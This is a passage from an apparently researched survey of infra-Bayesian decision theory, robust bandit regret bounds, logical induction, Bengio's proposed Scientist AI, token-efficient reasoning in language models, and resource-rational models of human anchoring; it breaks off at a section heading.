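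Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism. The master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates them with two urns made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a \$100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less if the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability for red can explain this, because the two bets on an urn would have to be worth \$100 together, and so \$50 each if valued equally. If the credal set for the unknown urn allows any probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on it is worth \$40 in the worst case, while each bet on the known urn is worth \$50. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had derived expected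 utility.

In Omega's game, the credal set includes every way in which the choice of question might depend on the answers. Any fixed pair of bets then has a negative worst-case expectation, so the agent declines. If the agent could choose its bets by tossing a coin whose result Omega couldn't foresee, it would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and would earn 5 cents a round on average even in the worst case.

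An infra-Bayesian agent usually considers several hypotheses, each a credal set $\kappa_h$ with its own credence $\pi(h)$. It values an option at

$$\sum_h \pi(h)\, \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\kappa_h}[f],$$

so it averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian does and assumes the worst only within each one. If every credal set has a single member, this is ordinary expected utility.

### Bandits with an adversary

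Most of the theorems concern *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the outcomes of the arms it chooses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a *robust bandit* by a set of arms $X$, a set of outcomes $D$, a reward function $r(x,y)$ and a class of hypotheses $H$. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ over outcomes to each arm $x$. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ at the start. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks an arm $x_t$, the adversary picks any distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, and the agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives $r(x_t,y_t)$. The adversary can base its choice of distribution on everything that has happened so far.

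The worst-case value of an arm, the value of the best arm and the learner's regret are

$$v_h(x) = \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{h(x)}[r(x,y)], \qquad V_h = \max_{x} v_h(x), \qquad R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}[r(x_t,y_t)]\bigr).$$

The benchmark is therefore what an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The adversary represents everything about the environment that the hypothesis leaves open, and need not be a real opponent.

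Suppose that arm A pays a mean reward anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 and arm B pays 0.5, and that the agent knows this. The worst-case values are 0.3 and 0.5, so the agent chooses B. Over 1,000 rounds the results are:

| | A would pay 0.3 | A would pay 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always B: reward | 500 | 500 |
| Always B: regret | 0 | 0 |
| Always A: reward | 300 | 900 |
| Always A: regret | 200 | −400 |

A Bayesian who considered every mean from 0.3 to 0.9 equally likely would expect 0.6 from A and start with A. Choosing B protects the agent from losing 200 if A's mean is 0.3. If A's mean is 0.9, the agent forgoes 400 but still has no regret, because the benchmark is only 0.5 per round.

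This looks excessively pessimistic, and in a problem this small the agent can avoid the sacrifice. It could play A as long as A's total stays above 0.5 per round, with a margin for bad luck, and otherwise switch permanently to B. In the worst case it would lose only that margin, and it would collect nearly 0.9 per round if A's rewards stayed high. Under the strict worst-case rule, the agent should always play B, but either policy satisfies the low-regret criterion. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, the existing algorithm Exp3 achieves low regret on robust bandits. Exp3 does nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight, so it would also learn to play A if A's rewards were high. But its regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so this solution fails when there are very many.

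Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a more general reply to the charge of pessimism. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favorable true one guarantees. If the class also includes the hypothesis that A yields at least 0.85, and A in fact yields 0.9, then low regret requires a reward of at least about 0.85 per round. The pessimism therefore applies only to regularities that no hypothesis in the class describes. But such hypotheses can't always be added freely. According to Kosoy's thesis, regret bounds are often poor when the reward is the only feedback and each hypothesis is just an inequality on the mean reward.

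Assuming the worst can also restrict which preferences an agent can act on. Suppose an agent thinks that extra copies of exactly the same experience matter less and less. If it knows nothing about some part of the universe, the worst case is that this part already contains countless copies of every bad experience and no good ones. Causing one more bad experience then makes almost no difference, while causing a good one counts in full, so the agent acts as if nothing had negative value. This *monotonicity principle* holds in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory. Kosoy acknowledges that this is a serious problem but replies that it arises only because that version allows anything to be happening somewhere unobserved. That assumption makes the mathematics work well when an agent revises its basic picture of the world, but it is not known whether the theory needs it.

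### Updating without abandoning the plan

In longer problems, an agent learns things partway through and must revise its beliefs. Conditionalizing every distribution in the credal set separately, the obvious method, can make the agent abandon a good plan.

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, guesses red or black, and wins 1 if the guess is right. Let $y$ be the probability of yellow, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3. A plan to say "red" wins with probability $1/3 + y$, which could be as low as 1/3. A plan to say "black" wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 whatever $y$ is. The agent therefore plans to say "black".

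Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditions each distribution separately, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1. Red has the better worst case, so the agent switches to red, although it had planned for this situation. Black now looks worst under the distributions that made yellow very likely, and conditioning discards the fact that those distributions were good for the agent overall.

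The infra-Bayesian update keeps it. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* sets out the rule, each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is an *offset*. The pair assigns a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. Let $L$ equal 1 in the possibilities that agree with the observation and 0 in the others, and let $g$ be the return the agent gets in each possibility. The update is

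$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr).$$

The first part keeps the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without rescaling each distribution separately. The offset increases by the expected return from the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

In the urn problem, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$ at the start. After the update, each member gives red 1/3 and black $2/3 - y$, with an offset of $y$. Saying "red" is worth $1/3 + y$, and saying "black" is worth $(2/3 - y) + y = 2/3$. The worst cases are:

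| | Before the draw | Separate conditionalization | Update with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "red" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Say "black" | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The agent keeps to its plan because it still compares the same quantities as before the draw. A final step rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed return of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change the ranking of options. If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses as an ordinary Bayesian would. With more members, the agent must keep track of what it would have received if events had gone differently.

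### Predictors

The same framework covers some problems in which the environment predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows any prediction but assigns infinite utility to a false one. This never conflicts with experience if the predictor is never wrong. Since the agent plans for the worst case, and a false prediction is never the worst case, it plans as if the prediction will be correct. Taking one box is then worth \$1,000,000 and taking both is worth \$1,000, so the agent takes one box. In a later formulation, a false prediction leads to an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

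The offset matters in *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Planning to pay is worth \$499,950 on average, but an agent that forgets about tails after the coin lands heads sees only a loss of \$100 and refuses. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the tails branch as an offset of \$500,000 on the distribution in which Omega predicts payment. Paying then has a worst case of 500,000 − 50 = 499,950 dollars, and refusing has a worst case of zero, so the agent pays.

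The method fails if the prediction may never be tested. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the larger box empty. The agent then never sees that box full, so it can't prove the prediction false. Kosoy, discussing this case with Filan, explains that the theory requires a condition called *pseudocausality*, which means that what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

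### How quickly a learner can learn

Kosoy's thesis proved the main regret bound for a class of robust bandits. The bound covers hypotheses that constrain the average outcome by linear equations and leave everything else open. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day to reduce waiting. The residents of one neighborhood make a fixed number of trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. Standard bandit theory doesn't apply because it assumes either that each setting has a fixed distribution of results or that the results depend on the setting in a regular way. These drivers might all change their habits at once when a red light becomes slightly too long.

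The thesis gives an algorithm whose regret after $N$ rounds is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the constant were 1, the regret after a million rounds would be 1,000, or a thousandth per round. The constant grows with the number of unknown parameters and can become very large if the constraints are nearly tangent to the boundary of the set of outcomes. The algorithm picks the hypothesis with the highest worst-case value among those it hasn't ruled out, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes let it rule out more.

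Kosoy describes the modest benchmark as a trade-off for making such weak assumptions. Appel and Kosoy also defend the worst-case benchmark because it avoids a problem with measuring regret against the best action in hindsight. In some robust multi-step problems, any learner's regret by that measure grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Appel and Kosoy also extended the theory beyond linear constraints. They define the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up under hypotheses that its observations barely distinguish from its current beliefs. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how close to those beliefs the hypotheses must be. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, and the agent can estimate the environment well enough, its regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for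 some $p$ below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves this. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't always match. When the coefficient is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, for example, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$.

The estimation method is a prediction market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. Another bettor profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. It is needed because forecasts can agree with a hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent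 with the hypothesis but too high.

With these tools, they reduced the linear bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear. They also proved a bound for reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, where regret over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. But they did not show that these algorithms could run in a reasonable time.

### Slow learners that pass as efficient

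Kosoy and Pathak took up the question of computing time. They call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in $T$ and in the length $n$ of the problem's description, and its regret satisfies

$$R_T \le \mathrm{poly}(n)\; T^{1-\alpha}$$

for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. It might seem enough to require that the average regret per round tend to zero. But a hopelessly slow learner could then pass by means of *Pitt's delaying trick*. Suppose that a learner needs $2^n$ steps of computation before it can choose well. It can play any arm for the first $2^n$ rounds and postpone the computation until they are over. By then $T$ exceeds $2^n$, so the computation counts as polynomial in $T$. The poor early rounds add only a fixed amount of regret, which becomes negligible as $T$ grows without limit.

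For $n = 100$, the delay is about $10^{30}$ rounds, or 40 trillion years at a billion rounds per second. The inequality rules out such a delay. For example, at $T = 2^{100}$, a bound of $n^2\sqrt{T}$ would allow a regret of about $10^{19}$, far below the $10^{30}$ that the delayed learner might have accumulated. The polynomial factor matters as much as the exponent of $T$, because if the constant could grow faster than a polynomial in $n$, it could be large enough to allow the delay.

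Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for the case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome by linear equations that stay clear of tangency. A simpler version of their learner works in blocks of $m$ rounds. It keeps a set of the average outcomes it believes the adversary can produce, which is very small at first. It picks the arm with the best worst case over this set, so it begins by assuming that the adversary can do little harm, and plays that arm for the whole block. If the average outcome falls inside the set, the reward was about as good as expected, apart from random error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ per round. If it falls outside, the learner enlarges the set. Each enlargement multiplies the set's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log m$ of them can occur. The total regret is then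 roughly

$$m \log m + \frac{T}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which grows as $T^{2/3}$ for the best choice of $m$. Ending a block as soon as the outcomes become surprising reduces this to $\sqrt{T}$, an improvement found by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra from the researchers' notes. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, it reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

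Small changes make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints depend on the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome in a slightly more complicated way. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

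These bounds apply after any number of rounds, unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, so a finite record can be evidence against a claim of low regret. In the example with arms A and B, a network that averaged 0.35 over 1,000 rounds would have a regret of 150. The tester would have to know the true credal sets, which is realistic in an experiment the tester designed but not in the open world. The upper bounds are proved for particular algorithms, so they don't imply that a trained network will have low regret. The lower bound applies to every learner, including networks, but it only means that each one does poorly on some hypothesis in the class.

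### What low regret leaves open

An agent with low regret on all its hypotheses may still behave badly in an environment that none of them describes. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, examined how much infra-Bayesianism improves on ordinary learning theory in this respect.

Suppose that one action is always worse than another, and that an ordinary learner considers only bandits in which each action has a fixed distribution of observations. The learner could take the bad action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and the good action forever after. A long alternation is extremely unlikely under every hypothesis, so this policy has low regret on all of them. But in an environment that always alternates, the learner takes the bad action forever. With a broader class of hypotheses, the same problem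 arises for another sequence, such as one with a 1 at every square-free position (not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else.

Partial hypotheses can rule out some of these failures. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for taking the bad action and 3 points for each 1 it observes, and its hypotheses include "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0". The most harmful sequence this hypothesis allows has a 1 at all the remaining positions, which are two thirds of the total, so an agent that avoids the bad action loses an average of 2 points per round. The square-free sequence also fits the hypothesis, and about 61 percent of its bits are 1. An agent that took the bad action whenever it saw this sequence would lose 3 × 0.61 + 1, or about 2.8 points per round. The adversary would choose that sequence, and the agent would have high regret. An agent with low regret therefore can't have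 this flaw, although none of its hypotheses describes the square-free numbers exactly.

The argument works only if some hypothesis accounts for most of what goes well. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then several pleasant things happen that none of its hypotheses explains. An adversary able to prevent them would have done so, even if allowing them would have tricked the agent into touching the stove. The agent's regret bounds therefore place almost no limit on what it does next, and it might touch the stove again. A natural remedy is to add a hypothesis that unexplained events do at most a certain amount of harm on average, but it is unclear what period to average over. A fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. If the period is the agent's whole life, the class could include a hypothesis that the stove will produce gold after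 burning the agent for half its life, and the agent could test that only by being burned for that long. Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory.

Kosoy replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, as early chemists did when they mixed substances for no apparent good reason. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already learned that the stove burns, and that the weather shouldn't affect the guarantee. Kosoy conceded that regret bounds alone don't rule out the behavior, but she expected natural algorithms to avoid it unless some plausible hypothesis made touching the stove worthwhile. She then considered a stronger requirement, that the agent converge on a policy that would remain optimal if the environment were slightly noisy, but withdrew it after noticing that two true hypotheses may share no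 optimal policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

They also disagree about whether any set of hypotheses could be broad enough for the real world and still fit inside an agent. Matolcsi doubts that theory can settle this. Kosoy thinks such a set probably exists, because deep learning uses simple algorithms that acquire abilities across many domains. This shows that some broad learning is feasible, but not that what the networks learn resembles a collection of credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results make such a set harder to find, because even modest extensions of their linear case have no efficient learner unless NP-hard problems are easier than almost everyone believes.

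## Agents built from the theories

An agent can store and use very small collections of credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal et al., May 2026) described the first working infra-Bayesian learner. Building an agent provides different evidence from proving a theorem, because it shows that at least one system can follow the theory, how large that system is and how much computation it needs.

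### An infra-Bayesian learner with two arms

A hypothesis can contain infinitely many distributions, but the program stores only a finite list of the hypothesis's corners (extreme points), because the worst case always occurs at one of them. An update moves these corners but never adds one, so the list doesn't grow as the agent learns.

The list can become long when the designer sets up the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose there are ten hypotheses with two corners each. If the designer has no basis for assigning probabilities to the hypotheses, the program puts all 20 corners in one list. If the designer does assign probabilities, the program averages every combination of one corner from each hypothesis, which can produce a list of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners.

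Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian when its set has a single corner. They then gave it two arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 with a chance that could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its average reward can fall short of the better arm's by up to 0.3 per round, whereas always playing the first arm can fall short by 0.5. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and the first arm is better under some of those combinations. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread its credence evenly over the permitted range would also choose the second arm, so this experiment mainly confirms that the program follows its rule.

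In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds \$1 and the opaque box holds \$10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the average payoff is

$$10\,\bigl[p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\bigr] + (1-p).$$

This rises with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls if $\alpha$ is below it. The agent found the best policy at every accuracy tested. However, its program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Computing the ordinary expected payoff of each whole policy from this formula gives the same answer. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied had the harder task of learning from experience.

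In the most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

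| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Such a pull then lowers the expected score by 9.6 points, and an unnecessarily cautious pull in a safe world lowers it by 0.4. In a typical safe run, therefore, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and earned about 30 of the 70 points available.

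With the same numbers, a Bayesian would have needed only a little caution. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, it will avoid that arm if it assigns the risky world a probability above 4 percent. The Bayesian that did so badly started at 1 percent when the true probability was 99 percent. Under the worst-case rule, the designer doesn't have to choose a starting probability, but the agent gives up most of the available reward in safe worlds.

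The program contains no neural network and handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no states, so an action can't change the situation the agent faces next. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues leave larger hypothesis classes, continuous states and learned approximations to future work.

### Running logical induction

Nobody appears to have built an approximation of logical induction that works beyond toy scale. Alex Flint's *Logical induction in Python*, available on PyPI, implements the 2016 algorithm directly and puts simplicity before efficiency. Its example performs two updates on a handful of sentences. After the first, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. Anyone who sold a share of the first sentence and bought a share of the second would gain at least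 a dollar, whatever the color of the sky. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues allows this, because it permits any prices for any finite time.

For ten sentences priced to the nearest cent, the algorithm searches $101^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$, possible lists of prices. A computer that tried a billion lists per second would need about 3,500 years to try them all, and for each list it would have to value the traders' purchases in up to 1,024 possible worlds. The package's user must also supply the traders, because working through every possible program would take far too long to reach any interesting ones. Its prices are therefore protected only against strategies the user thought of.

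### A plan to train a Bayesian

Engineers can train a network to approximate what a theory's algorithm would compute, instead of programming the algorithm directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own, and people could use it for research or to check the actions of other AI systems. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would answer questions with probabilities. The training objective would have a single optimum, the correct conditional probabilities, so more computation would bring the network closer to them.

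The plan changes the training data to keep the network from reproducing people's incoherent beliefs, which a perfect predictor of their writing would reproduce. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this change *contextualization* in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). If someone writes online that a drug is safe, the data would record that this person made the claim on that date. It would leave open whether the drug is safe, and the network would have to estimate the probability of that from all the evidence.

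The plan also addresses logical uncertainty. When the network can't judge a mathematical conjecture directly, a second component would propose intermediate statements, such as a proof sketch. The system would also estimate the probability of these statements and average over them to reach its answer.

Two further measures concern safety. Training must never favor a prediction because of the effects it would have once released, and a guardrail withholds any answer that the network expects to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove that at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous network is at most

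$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest proportion of dangerous networks, before training, among networks with nearly the same loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that proportion. This bound applies from the first step, unlike an asymptotic guarantee. But it follows almost immediately from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether the two numbers are small, and the researchers say that neither can be computed in practice. Tests could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that it is small.

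To illustrate why it might be small, they use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If 1 percent of networks made any given error and the errors were independent, only one network in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration depends heavily on it. If a single flaw, such as a blind spot for slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors and occurred in 1 percent of networks, then 1 percent of networks would be dangerous.

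Even a network that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly could be wrong, because the data may be too sparse or realizability may fail. The guarantee is also limited to harm from the network's own misalignment, so it doesn't cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse.

So far the plan has produced more theory than software. Bengio and colleagues (2026) specify requirements for contextualization but not a complete algorithm, and leave its empirical validation to future work. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, in June 2025 with \$40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. LawZero's listed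 research includes overviews of the proposal and a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations, but no trained Scientist AI.

### Teaching language models when to stop thinking

The theory of metareasoning has come much closer to everyday use. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token costs computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question $x$, a correct answer $y$ and a chain of reasoning $z$ that is $\ell(z)$ tokens long, the reward is

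$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z).$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and the last subtracts $\gamma$ for each token. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards and trained the original model on them. They repeated this five times, using 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

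The term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for all four chains, so it cancels in the selection step when the researchers subtract the average. Training therefore compares the chains with each other, not directly with answering immediately. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a chain ten tokens longer than another must make the correct answer about 2.7 times as probable to receive the same reward.

The baseline was STaR, an earlier method that keeps chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers, regardless of length. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, averaged 171 tokens of output, compared with 223 under STaR, and its accuracy (on a rescaled measure) was 50.1 percent, compared with 47.4. The larger Llama-3.1-8B averaged 146 tokens, compared with 215, and its accuracy was 63.5 percent, compared with 61.9. On a separate exam not used in training, the larger model used 28 percent fewer tokens than with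 STaR, but its accuracy was lower, at 36.4 percent compared with 40.2.

A model can save tokens by shortening its reasoning on every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues also compared questions the base model could answer without reasoning with questions it couldn't. The smaller model's chains were 50 percent shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34 percent under STaR. For the larger model the two methods were almost identical, at 36.0 and 35.9 percent, so it had learned to use shorter chains overall but was hardly more selective about where it shortened them.

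*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that this method improves the use of existing reasoning skills without adding new parts to monitor them. Several later systems do add such parts. *MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a separate controller to decide whether reasoning should continue, on the grounds that training one model both to reason and to regulate itself may disturb the reasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent, built around existing frontier models, that explicitly chooses what to work on next. The agent improved results in every matched comparison at its main budgets, across four benchmarks and three models, partly by using more of its budget.

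Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, kept a language model's weights fixed and trained a small network, called BELT, to read the model's internal activations. At intervals during the reasoning, BELT estimates four probabilities: that the model's current answer is correct, that its final answer will be correct, that it will have a correct answer at some later point, and that its current and final answers agree. A simple rule then determines whether to stop, maximizing accuracy minus a penalty per token. At a penalty of 0.00001, for example, another thousand tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

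This design keeps beliefs separate from preferences, as in the ideal agent. When the price of tokens changes, the four probabilities stay the same and only the stopping rule needs adjusting. On five mathematics benchmarks outside its training data, BELT cut output by an average of 41 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 51 percent for OLMo-3-7B-Think without reducing accuracy. OS-Pruner jointly learns what to read from the activations and when to stop, and is trained separately for each price. It saved 26 and 46 percent on the same two models, though the first figure varied widely between training runs. BELT also worked on programming problems and text-based games, although it was trained only on mathematics.

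These savings imply that the original models were far from bounded-optimal for a user who pays by the token, since a small addition achieved the same accuracy at about half the cost. The savings don't show that the improved systems are close to optimal, because nobody knows the best stopping rule for these models.

They also reveal little about how a network behaves if nobody trained it to weigh costs. BELT leaves the language model itself unchanged, so the careful stopping is a property of the combined system. In the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, both training methods started from the same base model, but only the method that penalized token use halved the model's reasoning on easy questions. The architecture allowed either behavior, and the reward determined which one the model learned. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites research by Fan and colleagues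 which found that ordinary reasoning models respond only weakly to how many points are at stake when they divide a token budget among tasks. Researchers have to test a network trained for some other purpose to find out whether it follows one of these norms.

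## Experiments on people

People think with limited time and memory, and no engineer trained them to take into account the resources that thinking uses. Psychologists have tested whether people do so anyway, often with resource-rational analysis, which they use to derive predictions about behavior from assumptions about those resources.

### From a problem to a predicted strategy

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, describe the method as a series of steps. The researcher states the problem that a mental ability solves and works out the ideal solution. The researcher then posits a set of elementary operations that the mind can perform, along with the mental resources each one uses, and derives the strategy that makes the best use of these operations. Finally, the researcher compares this strategy with what people do and, if the two differ, revises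 the problem or the operations and starts again.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)],$$

where $H$ is the set of strategies a given brain can carry out, $u$ is the value of the resulting judgment or decision, and the cost covers the time and mental effort that the strategy takes away from other uses. This is bounded optimality applied to one decision at a time. The researcher solves the equation, which may be intractable in general. People don't have to solve it in their heads if, as Lieder and Griffiths believe, evolution and learning have mostly done so already.

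An older method, which the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990, assumed as few mental limits as possible and predicted only which answers people would give. Resource-rational analysis also predicts the steps that lead to an answer, and therefore how long people take and which mistakes they make when they hurry.

### Why an anchor might be worth keeping

The most detailed application concerns *anchoring*. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Participants who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number had no bearing on the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust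 it too little.

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) derives this behavior from a penalty for adjusting. In the model, a person has beliefs about the unknown quantity but can't read the best estimate off them. She can only propose a small random change to her current estimate and compare how plausible the old and new values are. She adopts the new value if it is more plausible, and adopts it half the time if it is half as plausible. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to handle directly. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but after a few steps the estimate is still close to it.

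If the anchor is $a$ and the true value is $x$, the average bias left after $t$ steps is at most $(a-x)\,r^t$ in size, where $r$ is a number below 1. Each step therefore removes less error than the one before, while its cost in time, $\gamma$, stays the same. The best number of steps is

$$t^* = \arg\min_t\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|x-\hat{x}_t| + \gamma t\,\bigr],$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after $t$ steps.

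Suppose that someone is estimating a bus's delay, that anchors are typically 10 minutes off, and that each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Ignore the random scatter in the estimates. The first step removes 2 minutes of error, the seventh removes 0.52 and the eighth removes 0.42. If a step costs as much as half a minute of error, she should stop after seven steps, with 21 percent of the distance left. If time pressure doubles the cost, she should stop after four, with 41 percent left. The remaining bias in minutes is then:

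| Distance from anchor to truth | Seven steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

So the bias grows with the distance, and it grows faster when time is more valuable. The growth with distance depends on Lieder's assumption that people choose the number of steps in advance to suit the average problem. If she knew how far off each anchor was, and counted each step as equal to half a minute of error, she would take four steps from 5 minutes away and ten steps from 20 minutes away, and end up about 2 minutes off in both cases. But a person who knew the distance and direction would already know the answer.

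### Charging for time and for errors

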